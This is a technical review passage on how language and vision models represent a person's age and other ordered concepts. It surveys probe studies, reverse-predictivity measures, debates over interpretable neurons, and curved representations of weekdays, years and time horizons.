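Chatbot users rarely state their age, and when they use an age word, it may refer to someone else. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, designed their probes to address both problems. They studied gender, race and social class in four open models. They did not study age, but their method would suit it.

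They wrote 2,500 prompts in which users stated their own traits and also mentioned someone with different ones. A user might say "I'm poor" and add that a neighbor is rich. A probe that only detected the word "rich" would fail on these prompts, so this design avoids the main weakness of the experiment with "elderly employee". The AUROC was above 0.98 for all three traits in the three larger models, and above 0.92 in the smallest, OLMo2-1B.

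The same probes were then applied to conversations in which users mentioned only their occupation. The gender probe's output had a Spearman correlation of 0.79–0.87 with the share of women in each occupation in the three larger models. The class probe's output had a correlation with typical hourly wages of 0.70 in GPT-OSS, 0.43 in Magistral and 0.40 in Qwen3.

The class result is more relevant to age because wages, like ages, have many values in a natural order. A probe trained only on rich and poor users put the occupations between them in roughly the right order, at least in GPT-OSS. This is partial evidence that the model orders a trait's values along a single direction, which is a stronger claim than that the trait can be decoded. The equivalent test for age would be to fit a probe to users who say they are young or old, then test it on users who mention their first job, a mortgage or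 a grandchild.

Some evidence suggests that language models take a user's age into account. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used models' internal activations to measure how much expertise they attribute to a user. The prompts described the user's traits, including whether the user was an adult or a child. Age affected the estimate in every model tested, whereas gender and race had no significant effect. Because the experiment measured attributed expertise, it doesn't show how the models represent age itself.

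An informal experiment used linear probes to read the user's age group from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. It used 600 conversations that GPT-3.5 had written for four age groups (children, adolescents, adults and older adults). The experimenter added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained a probe for each group on the activation at the final token. Some probes reached 95% accuracy.

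The four probes each have their own direction, so their accuracy doesn't show that the age groups lie in order along a single one. An accurate separate probe for adolescents would even be evidence against a straight line, because a linear projection can't separate a middle group on a line from the groups on either side.

A plot of the first two principal components at layer 20 is better evidence that the age groups are ordered, because the conversations' positions shift gradually from the youngest users to the oldest. But the probes and the plot may partly reflect topic rather than age, since GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations to suit each group. In separate tests, a prompt about dinosaurs and candy activated the child direction, and one about retirement activated the older-adult direction. When a different user took over a conversation unannounced, the probes adjusted within about two turns,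 but a probe that detected only the current topic would do the same.

When the experimenter asked Llama directly which group the user belonged to, it answered "child" in most cases, whatever the user's age. The model may encode the user's age but be unable to report it. A simpler possible explanation is that "child" came first in the list of options. Only the first group named in an answer counted, so an answer that repeated the list would have counted as "child". Shuffling the options would show how much their order affected the result.

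Steering toward the correct group, by adding its direction at layer 20, made the answers more accurate. It also helped in a harder version of the task, in which Llama had to reply with a random code word assigned to the group, while steering away from the correct group made performance worse. This suggests that the directions influence what the model writes about the user's age. But the experimenter had to know the right answer to choose the direction, so the improvement doesn't show that the model could use its own estimate.

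### Film viewers in seven age groups

The survey by Lee and colleagues cites one statistical test of linear structure that includes age. They summarize its result as showing that embeddings align with gender, age and occupation better than they do under random pairings. Although the survey is mostly about language models, the embeddings tested for age came from film ratings rather than text.

*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used the MovieLens dataset, which contains a million movie ratings by 6,040 people. A model had turned each person's ratings into an embedding of 50 numbers, without seeing any personal details. Guo and colleagues then described each person with a list of yes-or-no entries for gender, age group and occupation.

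Their first test was canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the personal details and the weighted sum of the embedding entries that correlate most strongly. For the leading pairs of sums, the correlation was about three times as high as when they shuffled which details belonged to which embedding. It was also about 1.5 times as high after 300 rounds of training as after 5. But each weighted sum can mix all three traits, so the test doesn't show how much of the correlation is due to age.

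The second test isolates age better. Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each combination of two genders and seven age groups, which gave 14 averages. They left out each average in turn and predicted it by adding a gender vector to an age-group vector. The prediction for women of a certain age is, in effect, the average for men of that age plus the typical difference between women and men.

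The predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true averages, and the closest of the 14 averages was the right one 94% of the time. Both results were better than those from shuffled data (p = 0.01). This comparison is essential because, in the same paper's experiments on sentences, even an untrained version of BERT had a cosine similarity of 0.988, whether or not the labels were shuffled.

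So the difference between two age groups was similar for men and women, as one would expect if age and gender contribute separately to the embedding. But each age group had its own vector, and the test does not restrict how the seven vectors are arranged, so they could pass even in the perpendicular arrangement. The result supports a consistent, additive effect of age, but it does not show whether the age groups are in order or lie along a straight line.

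For text, Guo and colleagues tested concepts from requests to a digital assistant, such as a location or a film genre. Predictions for new combinations of these concepts had a cosine similarity of 0.78 in the sentence-embedding model SBERT, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels. This supports additive structure in text embeddings, but it isn't evidence about age.

Lee and colleagues point out that tests against shuffled labels can show that labels and embeddings are related, but not that the embeddings are organized along directions. Embeddings that arranged ages in a half circle would also pass such a test.

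### Age in years

None of these experiments fits a regression to people's ages in years, which gave the clearest results for faces. The closest evidence in Lee and colleagues' survey is that linear probes can read the release dates of books and the latitude and longitude of places from LLaMA-2 and Pythia, with accuracy leveling off about halfway through the network. A model that represents dates this way could plausibly represent ages the same way, but it usually has to infer a user's age from scattered hints instead of recalling a fact about a named object, such as a book's release date.

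A regression that predicts age in years would need writing by people of known age. The text shouldn't state the age, or the probe may detect the number itself, and some models represent numbers along a curve. Leaving out a whole decade of ages during fitting would test whether the direction extends to ages missing from the training data. Testing the probe on a different kind of writing from the one used to fit it would also help. People in their seventies write more often about retirement, for example, and a probe that relied on that topic would seem to have found an age direction if it were tested only on similar writing.

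## How much of the embedding a concept takes up, and along which axes

A direction that sorts people by age could account for half of the variation in an embedding or for a thousandth of it. It could align with a single neuron or involve all of them. A probe can be equally accurate in all of these cases, so it takes one separate test to show that the direction accounts for much of the variation and another to show that it aligns with a neuron.

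### Predicting the embedding from the concept

A linear probe predicts a concept from the embedding. Kutluozen and colleagues also do the reverse, predicting the embedding from concepts. If age, pose and lighting were the only things a network represented, and each moved the embedding along its own direction, those three values would be enough to reconstruct the embedding almost exactly.

They call such a network a linear world model of those factors. The definition requires that

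$$f(x) = W\tilde z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon(x)\rVert^2 \le \sigma^2\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

Here f(x) is the embedding of input x, and μ is the average embedding. The list z̃(x) holds the factors' values, transformed to be uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and W converts them into a vector. The remainder ε must be uncorrelated with the factors. The squared size of W equals the variance the factors contribute, so σ² is the largest allowed ratio of the variance of ε to the variance the factors contribute.

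Reverse predictivity is the share of the embedding's variance that the best linear prediction f̂ from the factors accounts for:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)-\hat f(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)-\mu\rVert^2}$$

In the earlier two-entry example, aging adds (1, 0) to the embedding and brightness, with four times the variance, adds (1, 1). A probe recovers age perfectly, but age contributes a variance of 1 and brightness contributes 8 (4 in each entry), so the reverse R² for age is only 1/9, or 0.11. Extra entries unrelated to age would lower it further without making the probe less accurate. For example, an embedding with one entry for age and 99 unrelated entries of the same variance has a reverse R² of 0.01.

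A low value isn't always the concept's fault. One number can only predict variation along one line, so a single factor can't beat the first principal component's share of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues prove the general version, in which r non-redundant factors can't exceed the ceiling

$$C_r = \frac{\sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

where the λ are the variances along the principal components, largest first. In the brightness example the ceiling is 0.95, so age reaches 12% of it.

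Spectral concentration measures whether the leading principal components reflect the factors, regardless of how much variance each component carries. It keeps as many components as there are factors, rescales them to equal variance, and computes the reverse R² for those components alone. In the brightness example it is 0.07, because the first component encodes almost nothing but brightness. The last test, transfer, checks whether a probe fitted under one condition works under another.

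We can apply reverse predictivity to the five age groups from before, varying only age. The jumbled line has the groups in the order 30, 50, 20, 60, 40.

| Measure | Line | Jumbled line | Half circle | Perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the best linear probe | 1 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Reverse R² | 1 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Share of ceiling reached | 1 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 1 |

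The reverse R² is 1 only for an evenly spaced straight line in the right order, so for the centroids of age groups it would combine a dimension count and an axis correlation in one number. The share of the ceiling is much less useful here, because the perpendicular arrangement varies equally in all its directions. Any of them counts as the leading direction, so the share is 1. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting the two numbers together.

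The measure is applied to individual images instead of centroids, so differences between images other than the concept lower its value. It therefore tests how much of the embedding the concept takes up, as well as the concept's shape.

### What a penalty on large weights does

In the earlier simulation with two hidden numbers, when each embedding had 1,024 entries, the reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay (the penalty on large weights) and 0.78 without it. Probes still scored perfectly in both cases.

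Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that a penalty on large weights explains this. Their network is trained to output the hidden numbers through a linear readout, which needs larger weights to read a number from a direction with little variance. A direction with a tenth of the spread needs a weight ten times as large, which makes the penalty on squared weights a hundred times as large. Giving the hidden numbers more of the variance reduces the penalty. By this reasoning, a network trained with weight decay to estimate age should have an age direction aligned with high-variance axes. CLIP and DINO models are not trained to estimate age, so this pressure does not apply to them.

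The other tests separated trained from untrained networks less clearly at this width. Spectral concentration in untrained networks rose from 0.16 with 4 entries to 0.71 with 1,024, compared with almost 1 after training. In the transfer test, the researchers fitted probes to the middle of the range of hidden numbers and tested them on the outer part. Even with the untrained network, the probes reached an R² of 0.89.

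### Where a real vision model falls

To test real models, the researchers drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Wild West. Every scene contains four people and two animals, and twelve numbers give their positions. The main results are for DINOv3-B/16. The last two rows of the table use the average embedding of the image's patches, and the other rows use the model's whole-image embedding.

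| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| R² of linear probes | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of ceiling reached (underwater scenes) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Probe correlation, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Probe correlation, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Linear probes recover the positions well, even though the positions account for less than a fifth of the embedding's variance. That share is concentrated in the top principal components. In the underwater scenes, 17 components cover 90% of it in the trained model, compared with 55 to 59 in the untrained versions. Kutluozen and colleagues place DINOv3 between a linear world model and a random network, which seems right.

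The 40–60% that Uselis and colleagues reported doesn't contradict this, because it covers only the directions their probes use, scaled to equal variance, whereas the reverse R² covers the whole embedding.

Training also explains less of these results than the comparison with an untrained network suggests. When the researchers used the raw pixels of shrunken images instead of a network's embeddings, linear probes scored 0.995, the reverse R² was 0.17, and the positions reached 42% of the ceiling. By all three measures, pixels are about as good as DINOv3 or better. Position is easy to read from pixels and age surely isn't, so a pixel baseline should be much weaker for age, but a study of age should still include one.

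The age axis fitted to UTKFace worked much less well on Adience, which could have been because of the different age ranges or the different photographs. In the drawn scenes, the positions have the same range in both styles, but the correlation still drops from 0.91 to 0.65 when an axis fitted to one style is applied to the other. A change of visual style alone can evidently lower the correlation considerably.

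Kutluozen and colleagues consider the transfer of probes between styles their strongest evidence that training creates shared directions, since the trained model's lead over the untrained one is about as large in the other style (0.42) as in the same style (0.41). The evidence is weaker for other encoders. Probes transferred with a correlation of 0.34 on trained CLIP and 0.31 on untrained CLIP, and they transferred better on an untrained ResNet-50 than on a trained one.

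A version of the test on an earlier set of drawings, each of a single smiling face, held out part of a concept's range. Probes fitted to only some face sizes predicted the others with an R² of 0.96 from the trained DINOv3 and 0.20 from the untrained one. Probes for skin hue failed on the held-out values in both models. Whether a direction extends to unseen values therefore depends on the concept, and we can't infer from either result what would happen with age.

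From the smallest DINOv3 model tested to the largest, the probes' R² rises from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse R² falls from 0.257 to 0.169, so bigger models don't get closer to a linear world model. Presumably the larger models also represent more of everything else in the picture. If the same holds for age, a better probe score in a larger model wouldn't show that age has become a more important axis.

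The results also depend on how the researchers code the factors as numbers. On 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of single objects, the untrained DINOv3 scored 0.56 higher than the trained one in reverse R² when hue was coded as a position on a circle. When hue was coded as a plain index, the trained model scored 0.08 higher. Results for age could also differ depending on whether it is coded in years, as age groups or as a logarithm.

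### Forty facial attributes

Kutluozen and colleagues come closest to studying age with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, including "Young". They sampled 20,000 photographs and treated all the attributes as a single set of factors.

| Embedding | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling, trained | Share of ceiling, untrained | Participation ratio, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
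| DINOv3-B/16, whole image | 0.170 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 48.2 |
| DINOv3-B/16, patch average | 0.245 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 32.1 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.192 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 45.6 |

The study gives no separate figure for "Young", but all 40 attributes together account for 17–25% of the variance, so "Young" can't account for more than that. An equal split would give each attribute about half a percent. Age probably accounts for more than half a percent, since it changes hair, skin and the shape of the face.

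The participation ratio (PR) also limits how much of an embedding's variance a single direction for age in years can account for. The square of the variance along the first principal component can't exceed the sum of the squared variances along all the components, so the first component's share of the total variance is at most 1/√PR, or 14–18% for these three embeddings. No direction has more variance than the first principal component, so the same limit applies to any straight line through the embedding. An age curve that bends through several directions could account for more in total.

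So age can't be the single dominant axis of variation in these models' face embeddings, though it could still be among the leading ones. It doesn't need a large share of the variance to be useful. In the invented example where two photographs define an axis, age accounted for 5% of the variance, and the axis still reached a correlation of 0.75.

Kutluozen and colleagues explain that a low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen factors. A concept can still have an orderly representation and score low if it lies along a curve, if its direction has little variance, or if that direction is active for only a few inputs.

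Curvature can greatly lower the reverse R². Only age varies along the age curve calculated earlier from word co-occurrences, and a probe using just two of the curve's principal components reaches an R² of 0.99. The reverse R² is only about 0.43, because more than half of the variance comes from the curve's bends. A low reverse R² for age could therefore mean that age is curved or that it takes up little of the embedding. Repeating the measurement on age centroids is one way to tell which.

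### Neurons that respond to age

How much variance a concept has is a separate question from whether it lies along a single neuron. Researchers have looked for such neurons in face-recognition networks for more than a decade.

Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, trained a network called DeepID2+ on about 290,000 photographs to tell some 12,000 people apart, without giving it labels for sex, race or age. Some neurons in its 512-neuron top layer still responded strongly to some of these attributes and hardly at all to others, including neurons selective for age groups. For the easiest attributes, the best single neuron classified about 97% of faces correctly.

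*Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding* (Diniz and Schwartz, 2021) makes a similar comparison in a ResNet-50 trained to recognize faces, using the CelebA attributes. The best single neuron averaged 77.4% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for the best whole layer. For sex the figures were 96.2% and 97.7%, and for eyeglasses 96.1% and 98.3%. "Young" is not among the 14 attributes with individual scores. The best neuron was also chosen from a very large number of candidates, since some layers have more than 800,000 outputs.

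These results show that a single neuron can be a good detector, but the concept's direction may still not run along that neuron. Suppose old and young faces differ by 3 standard deviations in one neuron and by half a standard deviation in each of 100 others. The first neuron alone sorts 93% of faces correctly. But the difference between the two groups' average embeddings has a participation ratio of about 13, so the direction from young to old spreads well beyond that neuron. Sun and colleagues' own account is closer to this example, because they describe whole subsets of neurons that an attribute switches on or off.

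A neuron selective for one age group also doesn't put ages in order. For example, a neuron that responds only to elderly people doesn't distinguish a toddler from a forty-year-old. If a network represented age only with a separate neuron for each age group, the groups would form the perpendicular arrangement, which has no order. Age would be both ordered and neuron-aligned only if a neuron's activation rose steadily from youngest to oldest.

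*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an older image classifier. It concludes that principal components describe the embeddings more completely than neurons do and are easier for people to interpret, because AlexNet distributes its representations over many neurons.

### Concept vectors in language models

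The broadest evidence for language models comes from the 1,036 concept vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activations for stories about a concept and for stories about its opposite, and its participation ratio is typically in the hundreds. A random direction in the 4,096-entry activations of Qwen3-8B would have a participation ratio of about 1,365, so the concept vectors are somewhat more concentrated than random ones but still spread over many entries. Age might be different, since the researchers chose concepts relevant to AI safety, but the pattern looks general because the study covers over a thousand concepts in three model families.

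Scherbakov and colleagues also found that the 1,036 vectors in Qwen together have only 10.3 effective dimensions. Six directions account for 64% of the vectors' total squared length, and 46 account for 90%. The leading direction, which they call valence, runs roughly from bad to good and accounts for 23–25% in all three models. The next few are about order, authenticity, self-expansion, humility about knowledge, and tradition.

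These are the main axes of a collection of concept vectors, which needn't be the main axes of the activations. The median concept has about two thirds of its squared length in the six shared directions. If stories about old people are sadder or more traditional than stories about young people, much of an age vector made this way could consist of valence or tradition.

One check of the valence direction used Amazon reviews, subtracting the average activation for one-star reviews from the average for five-star reviews. Two-star and four-star reviews, which were not used to find this direction, fell between the extremes in the right order at every layer. So sentiment, at least for group averages, passes the test on intermediate groups that studies of age in text have mostly not run.

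### Are individual neurons readable after all?

Scherbakov and colleagues found concepts spread over hundreds of embedding entries. Around the same time, other researchers argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.) Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata had earlier helped to popularize the view that neurons respond to arbitrary mixtures of things, with examples such as a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now argues that the evidence for this view was misread,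 and that many odd combinations arise when a neuron starts to detect related patterns, like one that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), provides more controlled evidence from another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, a second model could distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

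Two other groups reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

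The two lines of work measure different things, so they don't conflict. Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors belong to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its output. The architecture doesn't treat the entries of these vectors separately, so they aren't neurons in Elhage and colleagues' sense. The neurons that Goodfire and Anthropic study are hidden units in a part of each layer called the MLP. As Shone and Dunlap explain in *Part 2*, each of these neurons adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream.

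Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i and wᵢ its fixed vector. The difference between the residual stream for old and young people is then

$$\Delta h = \sum_i \Delta a_i\, w_i + \text{contributions from other parts of the model}$$

If a single neuron produced the whole age vector, the vector would point along that neuron's wᵢ, which has thousands of entries. If those entries were random, the participation ratio would be about 1,365 in Qwen3-8B, and the combined output of a thousand such neurons would have the same ratio. A participation ratio in the hundreds is therefore almost no help in determining how many neurons write a concept. One could estimate that number by computing the ratio from the differences Δaᵢ, weighted by the lengths of the wᵢ.

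A concept can be spread across many neurons even when each neuron is readable. For example, a model could have separate, clear neurons for pensions, wrinkles, grandchildren and the phrase "years old", with age spread across all of them. Shone and Dunlap found something like this for facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

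The claims about neurons have also drawn objections. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number kept growing. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Reading that many neurons would be a lot of work even if each were clear on its own. Goodfire's 92.2% figure also left out one component of the model that is always on. Including it raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from the reported 7.8% to about 18%.

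testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the question of which inputs researchers test neurons on, since interpretability matters most when a model meets something unfamiliar. The same worry applies to an "old person" neuron identified from ordinary text or ordinary photographs, which might turn out to respond to gray hair.

If Cammarata is right about how neurons develop, larger models may be less likely to have a single age neuron. In image models that Cammarata trained at different sizes, a small model might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. If the same happens with age, a small model might have one neuron for old people, and a larger one might have separate neurons for toddlers, teenagers and pensioners. Each neuron would be easy to name, but none would rank people by age.

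## Ordered concepts that lie on curves

A concept whose values lie on a curve takes up several directions, even though a single number, such as a person's age, gives the position along the curve. Researchers have looked for such curves mostly in language models, usually by averaging the activations for each value and examining the shape these averages form. Few of these studies include age, but several cover other ordered concepts with many values.

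### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for concepts that need more than one direction. Seeing activations spread over a plane isn't enough to identify one, because two unrelated one-dimensional concepts would also fill a plane. They therefore call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the plane gives coordinates a and b that meet either of these conditions:

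- **Separable.** The coordinates are statistically independent, so knowing a tells you nothing about b. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- **Mixture.** The coordinates are never active for the same input. Their example is dog breeds, with a separate direction for each breed.

Real activations don't meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues compute two scores:

$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < 0.1\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

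Here f is a point in the plane, and I(a;b) is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much can be learned about one coordinate from the other. M is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band around a straight line. A feature that is hard to split has a high S and a low M.

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder for layer 7 of GPT-2 small, grouped its directions into 1,000 clusters, and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. In three clusters, weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. The weekday cluster had an S of 0.95 bits and an M of 0.475. The researchers had already picked out these three clusters by eye, and a combination of the two scores ranked them 9th, 15th and 28th of the 1,000. Weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The researchers found few other interpretable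 features of this kind, and they don't know whether few exist or their method misses them.

A circle in the activations doesn't guarantee that the model can calculate with it. On 49 questions such as which day is "two days from Monday", GPT-2 answered 8 correctly, Mistral 7B 31 and Llama 3 8B 29. On 144 similar questions about months, GPT-2 answered 10 correctly, Mistral 125 and Llama 143. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation for the starting day or month to another point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation.

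The test of reducibility does not determine whether a single line orders a concept. If ages were spread evenly along a half circle, the horizontal position would determine the height, so the feature would count as irreducible even though the horizontal line puts every age in order. The perpendicular arrangement, which has no order, would count as a mixture because the dog breeds are arranged the same way.

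No single direction can put points around a full circle in order, but a linear probe can still score fairly well on them. For seven weekdays spaced evenly around a perfect circle, a linear probe for their order from Monday to Sunday reaches an R² of 0.66 and a Spearman correlation of 0.79. A correlation of that size for age would therefore be weak evidence that ages don't lie on a loop.

### How a line can order a curve

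Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, describes such shapes with a formula that also shows when a linear probe can order them. If z is the concept's value, its contribution to the activation is

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

where each u is a fixed vector and each f is a function of z. The curve has one intrinsic dimension because z alone determines the point. It occupies d linear dimensions because it takes d vectors to build it. A linear probe can read any weighted sum of the functions, so it can order the values if some weighted sum rises steadily with z.

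For a parabola, the functions are z and z², and the first gives the order. For a circle, they are cos z and sin z. Every weighted sum of those is another wave, which rises and falls, so no single direction keeps the points in order around the full circle. Adding z as a third function turns the circle into a helix, whose points stay in order along its axis however many times it winds around.

Modell tested the idea on 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using layer 16 of Llama 2-7b. Modell used half of the works to find the functions of the release date that a linear readout predicts best, and the other half to check the predictions. The most predictable function was very close to the year. But other functions were predictable too, and after a rotation the top five roughly separated the decades, with an R² of 0.34–0.44 on the held-out works.

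One direction in this model tracks the year, but release dates appear to lie on a curve, since no linear readout can single out the middle of a straight line. Of the seven claims about age, the one about order along a line would then hold for release dates, but the one about straightness would not.

### Brackets, tables and numbers

Three studies from 2026 measured the shapes of ordered concepts that don't repeat in a cycle. Bassi and Tomar (2026) covered the most kinds of concept in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*. They used Gemma-2-2B (26 layers), Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Qwen3-4B (36 layers). For each concept, they computed one centroid per value and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the centroids. The table gives the range across the three models, with probe scores from the best layer.

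| Concept | Values | Components needed | Probe on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 11 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Column in a table | 9 | 1 | 98–99.6% correct |
| Row in a table | 15 | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Indentation of Python code | 6 | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 9 | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Concepts that need fewer components aren't always easier for probes to decode. Bracket depth needs one component but has the worst classifier, while indentation needs two or three and is easy to decode. Numbers give the clearest reason for caution about age, because their centroids show no clear progression from small to large, yet a linear regression still predicts part of the magnitude in all three models.

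The result for brackets is also weaker evidence of a line than it looks. In Bassi and Tomar's example from layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 points in a direction of its own, while depths 2 to 10 are almost identical. A single outlier can make a shape look one-dimensional. Suppose ten centroids are in a perpendicular arrangement, each 1 unit from their common center, and an eleventh is 10 units from that center, at right angles to the rest. One component then holds 90% of the variance, although ten of the eleven values have no order. A study of age that included a few babies among adults could have the same problem.

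Bassi and Tomar suggest that a concept forms a simple curve if the model can compute it from the current token, and a more complicated shape if the model has to combine information from several places. A chatbot user's age would form a more complicated shape, since the hints are scattered through the conversation. But the rule is based on four tasks, and bracket depth fits it poorly because the same bracket can occur at any depth.

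They also warn that centroids can lie on a curve while individual tokens are scattered far from it. As a partial check, they replaced each token's component along the top three directions with the component from a token that had a different value. This reduced the probes' accuracy at least 28 times as much as the same replacement along random directions. The result shows that the information is concentrated in those three directions, but not that the model's output depends on them.

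### Where a straight line comes from

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, gives an argument for why ordered values might end up on a straight line. Suppose that a model only has to say which of two items ranks higher, and that it does so by comparing their projections onto a direction w. Training shows it only neighboring items, whose projections must differ by at least γ, and weight decay keeps the embeddings h as short as possible:

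$$\min \sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot h_{i+1} - w\cdot h_i \ge \gamma$$

Any part of an embedding at right angles to w adds length without helping the comparison, so the best solution has no such part. The items then lie on a line in the right order, with neighbors a distance γ apart.

Small one-layer networks trained on such comparisons behaved roughly like this. With 15 items, the first principal component had a correlation of 0.96 with the true rank at the point in training when the network did best on unseen pairs. The order didn't form without weight decay, and it partly broke down with further training. Kutluozen and colleagues also found that weight decay pushed a trained quantity toward the main axes of an embedding, so the two results support each other. But the argument assumes that the model only has to compare items, whereas a language model also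 has to do things such as telling the 1980s from the decades on either side.

Singh then looked for rank lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B by feeding it the ten digits, the twelve months, and size words from "tiny" to "gigantic", one at a time. One of the top principal components, the second, had a correlation of 0.81 with the order of the digits. The first did not order them as well because 0 lies far from the other digits along it. For months, the correlation was only 0.41. Singh describes the size words as the most tightly ordered in one part of the paper but ranks them below the digits in another.

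Singh concludes that digits and size words lie on approximately straight lines, and that months don't because the calendar is a loop. The correlations don't establish either claim, because they measure whether items are in order, not whether they lie on a straight line. Singh also takes the strongest correlation among the top three components, which would average about 0.4 for twelve random vectors. The figure for months is no higher than that, but a perfect circle could give anything up to 0.79, depending on the direction. The 0.81 for digits is well above the chance level of about 0.45.

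The three concepts don't seem to share a direction, which is the study's most interesting result for age. The cosine similarity between probes for different concepts was below 0.2 at every layer, so the model apparently has no general "more" direction that covers digits, months and sizes. If so, it might also use separate directions for the numeral in "a 34-year-old nurse" and the word "elderly". However, Singh fitted each probe to about a dozen items or fewer, so the low cosines could partly reflect sampling noise, as in the small samples of Scherbakov and colleagues.

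### From one day to five hundred years

Gupta and Shenk have the cleanest data on an ordered concept. They wrote about 500 sentences about waiting for something, each in ten versions that differ only in the time phrase, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". The centroid for each time phrase averages over the same sentences, so differences in content cancel out. They tested every layer of seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

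Their direction comes from a probe trained to distinguish short horizons from long ones in other sentences, and they use it to place all ten time spans. The projections rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the time span, with an average R² of 0.905–0.954 depending on the model. Some of the phrases, such as "in a decade", had appeared in the probe's training sentences, but only with the label "long", so the labels gave no information about their order.

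Gupta and Shenk conclude that the models encode the length of time on a logarithmic scale, not merely the order. There is good evidence for order along a line but only weak evidence for a logarithmic scale. Logarithmic length and order are hard to distinguish in the data because the ten time spans are spaced so that their logarithms have a correlation of 0.995 with their ranks. The logarithmic fit was better by 2.6 to 4.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard scale for comparing statistical models, but by the researchers' own rule a difference below 6 is inconclusive.

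The path between the centroids is far from straight. A straight line has a tortuosity of 1. The main text describes tortuosity as falling toward that value in the middle layers, but the appendix gives averages of 3.25–4.76 for the middle third of each network. The first layers score 4.87–7.97. The half circle scores 1.53, and ten mutually perpendicular centroids would score at least 9.

At a tortuosity of 4, a path of equal steps moves nearly four times as far sideways as forward with each step. This is consistent with the good fit along the probe direction, since a helix can be just as winding and still have its points in perfect order along its axis. Some of the sideways movement may come from wording, because "next week" and "next month" share a word that "in six months" lacks. Ages in text could show the same effect, for example between "a toddler" and "a three-year-old".

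Gupta and Shenk also moved activations from short to long horizons, either in a straight line or along the fitted curve. By their measure of how natural the intermediate states were, the two routes were indistinguishable at most layers, even though the curve is much longer.

### Do the points between centroids mean anything?

All these curves connect a limited number of centroids, and one can draw a smooth curve through any set of points. If the stretches between centroids don't correspond to anything, the curve is partly an artifact of the fitting. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits such a curve to ages in Llama 3.1 8B, so the same concern applies to age.

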